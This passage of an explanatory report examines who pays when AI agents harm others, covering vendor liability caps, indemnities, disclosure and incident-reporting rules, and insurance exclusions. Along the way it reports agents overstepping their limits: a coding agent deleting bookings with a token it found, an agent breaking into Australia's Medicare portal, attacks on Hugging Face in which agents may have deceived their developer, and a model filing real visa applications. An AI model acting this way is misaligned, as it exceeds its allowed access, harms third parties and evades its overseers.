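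Now suppose the firm has also capped its liability to its customer at $100,000. The customer recovers $100,000 and bears the remaining $900,000. The firm can still reclaim $60,000 from the vendor, so its net cost is $40,000.

Finally, suppose the firm has no cap against its customer but has only $200,000 in assets. It becomes insolvent, and whoever winds it up collects the vendor's $60,000. If the customer is the only creditor, it receives $260,000 and loses $740,000. If the firm owes other creditors another $1,000,000 on equal terms, the customer receives half of the $260,000, or $130,000. The customer has no contract with the vendor under which to claim the rest.

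| Situation | Customer bears | Deploying firm bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps, and everyone can pay | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor's cap of $60,000 | $0 | $940,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor's cap, and firm's cap of $100,000 | $900,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor's cap, and firm insolvent with $200,000 | $740,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |

The vendor's cap alone reduces the firm's care only slightly. With $940,000 at stake (s = 0.94), the firm spends about $31,000 on safeguards, close to the best amount of $32,200. Adding the firm's own cap cuts s to 0.04, far below the 0.2 at which the firm stops spending on safeguards unless its customers press it to do more. The firm with $200,000 in assets is at exactly 0.2, so it also spends nothing.

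The law restricts some of these clauses. Under English law, for example, a business cannot limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a cap in its standard terms usually has to be reasonable. The patient with the infected wound could therefore ignore a cap in the clinic's terms, but the haulage company might be bound by one.

### Bargaining over care

The usual defence of such clauses is that the customer agreed to them and presumably got a lower price in return. The economist Ronald Coase gave this idea its classic form in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), with the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will settle on the same number of cattle and the same fences whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, so the law affects only who pays whom. Coase knew that bargaining usually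 has a cost, and he spent much of the article on the consequences.

In the worked example, suppose the contract frees the firm from all liability to its customer for harm the agent causes. Spending $32,200 on safeguards would cut the customer's expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000. That reduction is worth $80,000 to the customer, so both sides gain if the customer pays the firm an extra amount between $32,200 and $80,000 for the safeguards. If they make this deal, the firm takes the best level of care even though it would owe the customer nothing after an accident.

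Like a price discount, such a deal works only if the customer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. Contracts can make this harder. Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026), which covers a range of business software, including AI features, forbids customers to use the services to monitor their "availability, performance or functionality" or to benchmark them. Salesforce probably meant this for competitors, but the clause also applies to ordinary customers. Yet Salesforce's AI use policy (2025) makes each customer responsible for determining whether its own use is safe. Anysphere more sensibly lets customers share benchmark results if they include everything others need to repeat the test.

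The time and expense of bargaining are another obstacle. A haulage company that sends dozens of drivers to the clinic might negotiate over how the booking agent works, but four hundred patients with $150 each at stake will not. Each patient would also prefer that somebody else paid for safeguards that protect them all.

Most small businesses that buy an agent are in a similar position to the patients, because they click to accept the supplier's standard terms. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, but these rarely become public, so there is little evidence of what terms they obtain. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that vendors and their business customers are already negotiating over who pays when an agent goes wrong. It relies on an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, and law firms earn fees from such negotiations.

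TermScout reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33% indemnified customers against intellectual property claims. TermScout sells contract reviews, so it gains when firms worry about their contracts. If its figures are right, the biggest providers' copyright indemnities are better than what most of the market offers.

Some suppliers have since changed their standard terms, in different directions. Linear (2026), which makes project-management software, added an indemnity for intellectual property claims in terms that apply to existing customers from 11 July. It also extended its liability caps, which had protected only Linear, to its customers. Vercel, a web-hosting company, updated its software marketplace terms so that customers are bound by the actions of third-party tools they have authorised. This presumably covers mistaken orders placed by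 an AI agent.

The two Anysphere contracts suggest what bargaining power can achieve. An organisation that signs the fuller agreement gets a warranty and a copyright indemnity that the standard terms lack. But under both contracts, the customer bears the risk of code that the agent runs without approval. Suppliers have been willing to compete on copyright cover, but there is no public sign yet that customers have persuaded them to cover agents' mistakes.

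### Who ends up with the risk

An indemnity can make everyone safer if it puts the cost on the party best able to prevent the harm. Suppose 100 firms use a vendor's agent, and each faces a 2% risk of a $1,000,000 loss. By spending $100,000 on better testing, the vendor could halve the risk for every firm. That would prevent one $1,000,000 loss on average, which is far more than the testing costs. But if the vendor's liability is capped at $60,000 per firm, the testing saves it only $60,000 on average, so it will skip the testing unless it can recover the cost through higher prices. If the vendor indemnifies all 100 firms in full, the testing saves it $1,000,000 on average.

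A vendor's promise to cover every loss would go too far, however. The clinic decides whether its agent can delete records and whether to keep backups. If the vendor paid for everything, the clinic would have little reason to make either decision carefully, so the deploying firm should bear some of the loss. Xu and colleagues argue that because providers disclaim so much, organisations keep people reviewing their agents' work so that somebody remains accountable. They regard routine review as a drag on automation, but it protects patients and drivers.

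Providers have a fair case for making customers responsible for oversight, because a model provider cannot know, for example, that a blank field in one clinic's diary means nothing. The case is much weaker for faults in the model itself, because the clinic can neither see nor repair them.

Indemnities can also run from the customer to the supplier, which lets a strong supplier push risk onto a small customer. Under OpenAI's business contract, a customer that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI's losses and legal fees if an outsider brings a claim related to that application. The clause makes no exception for claims where the model was at fault, and the 12-month cap does not apply to it. If an outsider won $1,000,000 from OpenAI over a small company's booking agent, OpenAI could demand the whole sum from the company.

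Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules, but not every claim related to what they build. They owe nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of the contract. Salesforce is stricter with users of its free services. It accepts no liability to them, or at most $1,000 where the law does not allow a full exclusion, while they are "fully liable" to it for damages arising from their use. Giving software away is some excuse for promising little, but it does not explain why users should face unlimited liability.

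A small firm's indemnity is worth only as much as the firm can pay. If the booking company had $200,000, it would go bankrupt and OpenAI would still bear $800,000 of the stranger's claim, so OpenAI would keep a strong reason to prevent the accident. An indemnity therefore shifts risk most effectively to medium-sized customers, which can pay but perhaps don't have enough influence to refuse the clause.

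### People who sign nothing

A contract binds only its parties, so a vendor that owes a bystander $1,000,000 owes the full amount even if its contract with the deploying firm caps its liability. Their contract can only settle which of them finally pays. Frankfurt Kurnit lawyers say in an analysis quoted by PYMNTS that such arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

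In this respect a bystander is better off than the downstream customer in the table, who had to accept $100,000. But this does not help the florist, who has no claim, with or without a cap.

Coase's argument fails for bystanders because they take no part in the bargaining. The clinic could not have negotiated with the florist beforehand, because nobody knew which digit the agent would get wrong. It would have had to negotiate with every telephone subscriber in the area to include everyone who might receive the calls.

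Better bargaining between the companies would not solve this. Suppose the $1,000,000 harm falls entirely on bystanders, who recover 30% of it. The vendor and the deploying firm trust each other, share all their information and give each safeguard to whichever of them can provide it more cheaply. They will still spend only $8,100 on safeguards, because spending $32,200 would cost them another $24,100 and reduce the compensation they expect to pay by $14,000, leaving them $10,100 worse off.

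If the companies took full care, the bystanders' uncompensated losses would fall by about $32,700. The bystanders could pay the companies $10,100 to do so and still come out well ahead, which is the kind of deal Coase had in mind. But the florist can't offer that deal in time, because the florist learns that the clinic has an agent only when patients start calling, long after the clinic and its vendor have decided how much to spend on safeguards.

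## Who must be told about an agent, and about its errors?

Few laws, if any, would have required the clinic to warn the florist about its booking agent or to admit the error afterwards. Laws that require advance notice of an AI agent mostly protect people who talk to it. When the law requires companies to report an agent's errors, the reports mostly go to officials. Victims have a right to be told about an error mainly when it exposes or destroys their personal data.

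### Telling people that an agent is at work

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to ensure that people who deal with a system directly know it is AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents. An agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

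The disclosure must also be noticeable. The European Commission rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, and general statements such as "Services on this website use AI". An agent's email could instead carry a label at the top. Providers can omit the notice if the AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but this exception is narrow because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

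If the clinic were in the EU, its agent's messages to patients would probably have had to disclose that an AI sent them and name the clinic. This is not certain because Article 50 covers two-way exchanges, and patients could phone the number in the message but perhaps not reply to the agent. However, the guidelines also count AI messages that prompt a human response. The notice must come no later than the first contact, which for many patients was the cancellation, so they would have learned about the agent from the message that harmed them.

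Article 50 would not have required anyone to tell PocketOS's customers about the coding agent, even if everyone involved had been in Europe. The agent dealt with the company's own staff, who knew what it was, and with Railway's servers, and the guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach people. The rental companies and drivers never communicated with the agent.

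Under another part of the AI Act, a business that uses a "high-risk" system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people, even if they never interact with the system. Hiring software is on the high-risk list, so employers would have to tell job applicants in Mobley's position. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts to August 2028. An ordinary booking system or coding agent is unlikely to be on the list.

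American states have passed narrower laws. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The clinic's agent did neither. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose that it is using AI when a consumer clearly asks, and members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk exchanges such as personalised medical advice. A law Maine passed in 2025 prohibits businesses from using chatbots that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human, unless the business discloses that they are not. All three laws apply only to conversations between AI and people, so none would have applied to the agent at PocketOS.

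The law of agency has dealt with hidden parties for much longer. It calls the person or organization an agent acts for the principal. Riedl and Desai explain that outsiders need to know that a principal exists so that they can decide whether to do business with it, and need to know its identity so that liability falls on the right party. If a human agent makes a contract without revealing the principal, American law generally binds the agent personally, which gives the agent good reason to reveal the principal. The outsider can usually hold the principal to the contract as well after discovering who it is.

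This arrangement works badly for software, which has no money and cannot be sued. An outsider who contracts with an unlabelled AI agent must find the firm behind it or go without a remedy. The EU requires an agent to disclose whom it acts for, which solves this problem, but only for people who deal with the agent. The drivers had no contract with PocketOS's coding agent, so the rules on hidden principals would not have helped them.

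### Reporting errors

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. They have 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit, starting on 1 January 2027.

Very few accidents must be reported under either law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that both laws and a similar one in Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The $1,000,000 loss in the worked example is a thousandth of that damage threshold. The duty to report also falls on the model's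 developer, so a clinic or a small software company would not have to report anything.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack on Hugging Face qualified because, although the agents may have deceived OpenAI, the limited financial losses and lack of injuries fell far short of a catastrophe. They also pointed out that the test is circular, since officials often need the information in a report to tell whether a model was deceptive or dangerous. California officials later said that the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

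GovAI adds that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face. The EU requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice gives them between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, a report must include, among other things, the harm, the affected parties and the root cause. This is much more than the date and short summary that Arnold and Llerena say the American state laws require. But the reports go to officials, and GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

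When the EU's high-risk rules apply, they will also require serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported. Unlike the other AI laws, they will require the deploying firm, too, to inform the provider and the authorities. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting on a much wider range of agents, including those that run on openly available models. That would cover many small firms that current laws leave out.

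Data breach laws are older and more useful to victims. All 50 American states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some states also require companies to notify regulators, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws apply whether the cause was an AI agent, a hacker or a lost laptop.

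However, American breach laws generally concern exposure, so an agent that deletes a customer's booking without revealing it to anyone will usually trigger no notice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers accidental loss and destruction. Had PocketOS been in the EU, it would have had to tell the rental companies about the deletion without undue delay. The companies would then have had 72 hours to tell a regulator, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone at risk. They would have had to tell the drivers only if the risk to them was high. A missing car booking probably doesn't meet that standard, but the clinic's deleted referral notes might, because a patient's treatment could depend on them.

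| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Injury or catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | 15 days | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU code of practice | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | EU and national officials |
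| EU high-risk rules, mostly from December 2027 | Providers, with a duty on deploying firms to alert them | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, among others | Up to 15 days | National officials, not victims |
| US state breach laws | Companies holding personal data | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies | The people affected, sometimes officials |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | Loss, destruction or exposure of the data | 72 hours for officials | Officials, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

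Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Victims can read these disclosures too, but an accident can disrupt a bakery for a week without mattering to a large company's investors, in which case this rule doesn't require the company to disclose it.

None of the breach laws expressly requires the notice to mention that an AI agent was the cause. A victim may learn that their data is gone without knowing that a poorly supervised agent deleted it, which they would need to know to argue that the firm was careless.

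### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released after a senator's request.

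OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

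If OpenAI did not know about the breach until its review, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before a legal deadline would normally have started. Deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days start when a company discovers an incident, so they give it no reason to search harder for incidents. A 72-hour rule that covered this breach would have required a notice by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before the actual notice. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not have helped even if they had applied in Australia, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

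The delay mattered even though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, because Services Australia could not fix the weakness until it knew about it, and anyone else could have used it in the meantime. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

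### The White House's warning

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. The company had asked the model to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. Hoefer writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

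On 9 October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by warning that "companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate delay or a failure to take responsibility. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force did not specify the consequences it threatened and that legal experts doubted whether existing law was strong enough. Weeks earlier, however, Merken and Scarcella had found no federal law that generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour. Hoefer adds that within days of the warning, the task force put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials.

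The threat lasted about a month. The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage reporting, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Ketan's post on a software company's blog, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026), states that the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, because fear of punishment discourages companies from sharing information. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force urged regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

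Both approaches have some logic. Companies will send fewer honest reports if they expect a fine for each one, and GovAI also recommends trying out legal protection for early, candid reporting. But they have little reason to report if they expect no penalty whether or not they do. Protection from regulators need not stop victims from suing, provided they find out what happened, which is less likely if the reports stay confidential, as companies usually want. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

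The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed voluntary industry scheme for reporting cyber incidents that involve AI agents, would do slightly more for outsiders. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the scheme would be open to businesses that deploy models as well as to developers. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A published report could also reach bystanders, but a firm that doesn't want to disclose incidents could decline to join.

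### What a notice is worth

A notice helps people only if they can use it to avoid the risk, demand a better price or sue. If PocketOS had told the rental companies that a coding agent was working on its systems, the companies could have printed each weekend's bookings on Friday. The drivers could have done little with the same information except carry a copy of their confirmation.

Advance notices rarely help patients weigh a clinic's price against how careful it is, because every clinic gives the same notice. To help, a notice would have to include something that differs between clinics, such as whether the agent can delete records or how often it has cancelled appointments by mistake.

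Notice after the fact can make it easier to sue. In the worked example, victims trace 60% of the harm to the firm and recover half of that. If a duty to notify victims raised the traced portion to 90%, s would rise to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The firm would then double its spending on safeguards:

| | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm traced to the firm | 60% | 90% |
| Share of harm paid (s) | 0.3 | 0.45 |
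| Spending on safeguards | $8,100 | $16,200 |
| Risk of the accident | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Victims' expected uncompensated losses | $46,700 | $24,400 |
| Total cost to society | $74,800 | $60,700 |

The total cost falls by about $14,100 a year, well over half of the waste caused by the low s. The duty would be worth having if it cost less than this saving to run. It should be cheap, because the firm must send notices only after an accident, which in this example happens about once in 22 years.

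The gain depends on the firm telling victims. If it reports only to officials who keep the report confidential, victims trace no more of the harm than before, and s stays at 0.3 unless the officials impose penalties of their own. Notice also doesn't help people who have no legal claim. The florist could identify the clinic as soon as the first patient rang, but still had no right to compensation. Even with clear notice, a patient who lost $150 will seldom sue.

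Evidence from data breaches suggests that notifying people has a modest benefit. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. People who receive these notices can watch their accounts or freeze their credit, whereas a driver who has already missed a trip can only ask for money.

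### How people respond to disclosure

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on how customers respond when a business discloses that it is using AI. A financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers to sell them loans, assigning each at random to a human caller or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as experienced staff, and about four times as well as beginners, when it did not identify itself. Purchases fell by almost 80% when it said at the start that it was a machine, and customers found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

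So people act on a notice if they get it early and can hang up. But the calls were otherwise the same, so the people called were responding to the word "chatbot". A clinic that spent heavily on testing its agent might lose as many patients by disclosing it as a clinic that spent nothing. People are far more used to AI now than in 2019, so the effect may have shrunk.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019) reports a similar reaction in a game in which two players do best by cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Bots got more cooperation than real humans did when participants believed the bots were human, but lost this advantage when participants knew the truth. A firm that discloses its use of an agent can therefore lose cooperation even when the agent works well.

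Neither experiment involved an agent that made a harmful mistake, so they can't show whether notices prevent losses. Research on restaurant hygiene grades comes closer, because the grades tell customers how one business differs from the next. Jin and Leslie (2003) concluded that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% because Los Angeles County made restaurants display letter grades from 1998. The study became a standard argument for disclosure. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the region just before grading began. Admissions then fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, so even a simple, visible grade may do less than its supporters hope.

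Most notices are harder to read than a letter in a window. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost all missed that clause. If every business that uses an agent adds a banner, people will stop noticing the banners. The EU's guidelines mention this danger. Under them, one prominent notice is enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier ones such as health advice.

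A firm can also use a notice as an excuse, arguing that customers who saw it accepted the risk. Under the EU's guidelines, meeting the notice requirement does not make the use of a system lawful, which should weaken this argument in Europe. A firm that has disclosed its agent may also feel less obliged to supervise it. In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who had to disclose that they profited from high estimates gave more exaggerated advice than advisers who did not have to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off.

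### Why firms keep quiet

The worked example also shows why firms would resist a duty to notify victims. The duty costs the firm about $8,100 a year in extra safeguards, while its expected compensation payments stay at $20,000. Victims gain about $22,200, but they don't decide whether to send the notice.

A firm has even more reason to stay silent once an accident has happened. If the harm is $1,000,000, the firm expects to pay $300,000 without a notice and $450,000 with one. It would send a notice voluntarily only if an early warning reduced the harm by more than a third, since 45% of the remaining two-thirds is also $300,000. An early warning will sometimes do that. If the clinic had sent out the correct number early on Monday, many patients could have rebooked before they were harmed. But when the damage is already complete, as it was for drivers whose trips had fallen through, a firm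 that considers only its own costs won't send a notice.

A fine can change this, but only if the firm is likely enough to be caught. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a law with the same maximum covered the firm in the example, and the firm had to pay the full fine plus the $150,000 in compensation if it was caught hiding the accident. Hiding it would still be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery were below about 13%. The chance may well be lower for an agent that works where no outsider can see it.

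Arnold and Llerena warn that, while reporting remains voluntary, the companies that reveal the most about their errors will face more scrutiny than those that reveal little. OpenAI's own disclosures, for example, led to demands for more information. But Claims Journal reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents involving its agents only after outsiders had made them public.

Accidents would be harder to hide if outsiders could trace agents more easily. GovAI recommends that developers make their agents easier to identify and that they preserve specified data about what the agents did. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, wants AI labs to release more data whenever their agents affect other people's systems, Claims Journal reports. An identifier attached to each agent's traffic would have let Hugging Face find out whose agents had broken in without waiting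 five days for OpenAI to tell it. It would not have helped PocketOS's drivers, who had no access to the company's logs and would still have depended on somebody at PocketOS deciding to tell them.

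## Will insurers cover what agents do to others?

Even if a victim identifies the firm whose agent did the damage and wins in court, the firm may be unable to pay. Liability insurance exists partly for this situation. The firm pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the compensation the firm owes to others, up to a limit.

The insurer pays only what the firm legally owes, so no policy would help the florist. Apart from its effect on how careful the firm is, insurance helps victims most when the firm is liable but can't pay all it owes. If a firm has $200,000 and owes $1,000,000, an insurer can pay the whole debt under a policy with a $1,000,000 limit, provided the policy covers what the agent did.

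### Which policy would pay?

Many firms hold several liability policies, and an agent's error could fall under any of them or none.

| Policy | What it usually covers | An agent's error it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, damage to physical property, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation | A patient's untreated infection |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Losses, including purely financial ones, from mistakes in the firm's services | The rental companies' lost Saturday at PocketOS |
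| Cyber | The firm's own costs after a security failure, and some claims by others | Customer records that an agent exposes |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims against executives over how they ran the company | A lawsuit over executives' failure to supervise agents |

General liability policies rarely cover purely financial loss, and the standard American form does not count electronic data as property. They therefore don't cover most of the harm a booking or coding agent can do to outsiders, and wouldn't cover it if a person had caused it. Professional liability insurance fits better, but a clinic's policy may cover only medical mistakes. If so, neither policy may cover the haulage company's claim over a booking error.

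Most cyber policies require a security event, such as somebody entering a system without permission. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. The clinic's agent had permission to delete notes, so nobody broke in. PocketOS's case is harder to classify because its agent used a valid token it had found in an unrelated file.

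In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over agents that escape their makers' control. According to a Chinese-language summary, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents had led insurers and their lawyers to examine whether the insurers would have to pay. One worry was that people would sue executives of AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and directors' and officers' insurers would have to pay. Shareholders bring many of the lawsuits that these policies cover, so a large payout could go to investors and leave Hugging Face's users with nothing.

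### Silent coverage

Many existing policies neither name nor exclude AI losses, so insurers and policyholders argue about coverage after a claim. Insurers call this silent coverage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. The figure is at best an informed guess, since they also report that many insurers don't ask about AI and so don't know how exposed they are. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

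Insurers faced this problem in 2017, when the NotPetya malware caused losses under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's of London, a market of specialist insurers, responded by requiring policies to explicitly cover or exclude such losses (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reports that existing products will probably absorb a few large AI losses before insurers treat AI separately.

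A victim can be better off when a firm's insurance policy doesn't mention AI than when it explicitly excludes it. American courts usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, so a policy that doesn't mention AI may well pay in the end. An explicit exclusion removes that ambiguity and leaves the victim with only the firm's own assets to claim against.

### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three exclusions for generative AI, which insurers may attach to their policies or ignore. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints all three:

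- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so physical harm stays covered.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for a firm's products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as "a machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Verisk's Joseph Lam told The Insurer (2025) that older kinds of AI had been in use for decades, but customers saw unique risks in generative AI.

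An agent that runs on a language model fits the definition because it produces text or code, even when it uses that output to delete a record. Trout and colleagues object that the definition groups systems that return content with agents that take actions, although the risks differ. Courts often read the words "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link, so an insurer might refuse a claim even when a person's mistake contributed more to the harm than the agent's did.

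If the insurer attached CG 40 47 to the clinic's general liability policy, the patient with the infected wound could no longer count on that policy for compensation. The haulage company would be no worse off, because the policy never covered its kind of loss. The form therefore removes insurance mainly where victims have the strongest legal claims.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies, which do cover financial losses. Fiduciary policies cover people who manage benefit plans. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the wording, which excludes any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, the exclusion could affect firms that never used an agent. If the haulier's policy contained it and the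 bakery sued the haulier over the missing flour, the insurer could refuse to pay because the clinic had used AI.

*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion, for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's own use of generative AI. This exclusion is narrower about whose AI use counts, but any connection between that use and the claim could trigger it.

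### How widely do insurers use them?

Insurers are adopting AI exclusions, but nobody has published a reliable count. American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval only permits an insurer to use a form. Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them when Insurance Journal published *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* in July 2026.

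There are some signs that insurers are using the ISO forms. The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. Research by another broker, Willis, cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either expressly covering it or excluding it absolutely. George Lewin-Smith, a founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but his prediction deserves less weight because Testudo was about to start selling the cover they remove.

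Cyber insurers seem more willing to keep AI losses in their policies. Claims Journal reports that most were clarifying how their wording applies to agents, and that QBE, a large insurer, sees AI as worsening familiar cyber risks. But some were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a Financial Times report that insurers were moving to cap cover for AI losses in cyber policies. Caps and narrower definitions are easier to overlook than an exclusion with AI in its title, and the law firm Fenwick warns that they may be shrinking cover.

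Competition may slow the spread of these exclusions, since a business that uses AI everywhere will not want a policy that excludes it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra than exclude AI. No leading court case had yet settled how far the exclusions extend.

The think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are unintentionally slowing AI. Third parties might welcome this, since fewer agents would cause fewer accidents. But they would be worse off if firms kept using agents without insurance.

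### Policies that name AI

Affirmative policies expressly cover AI losses. They differ considerably, and most are new. The table draws on Leung and colleagues and on Big I.

| Seller | Start | What it offers | Limit or main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | Backs an AI seller's guarantee that its product will perform | Tied to the terms of the guarantee |
| Armilla, with Lloyd's insurers | April 2025 | Liability for AI errors | Up to $25 million |
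| AIUC | July 2025 | Liability for agents' failures | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Testudo, with Lloyd's insurers | January 2026 | Liability for businesses that use other companies' generative AI | Not for AI developers or vendors |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability | For small businesses |
| Apollo, a Lloyd's insurer | Vehicle programme for Uber announced March 2026 | Liability for autonomous systems and agents | Focused on autonomous action |

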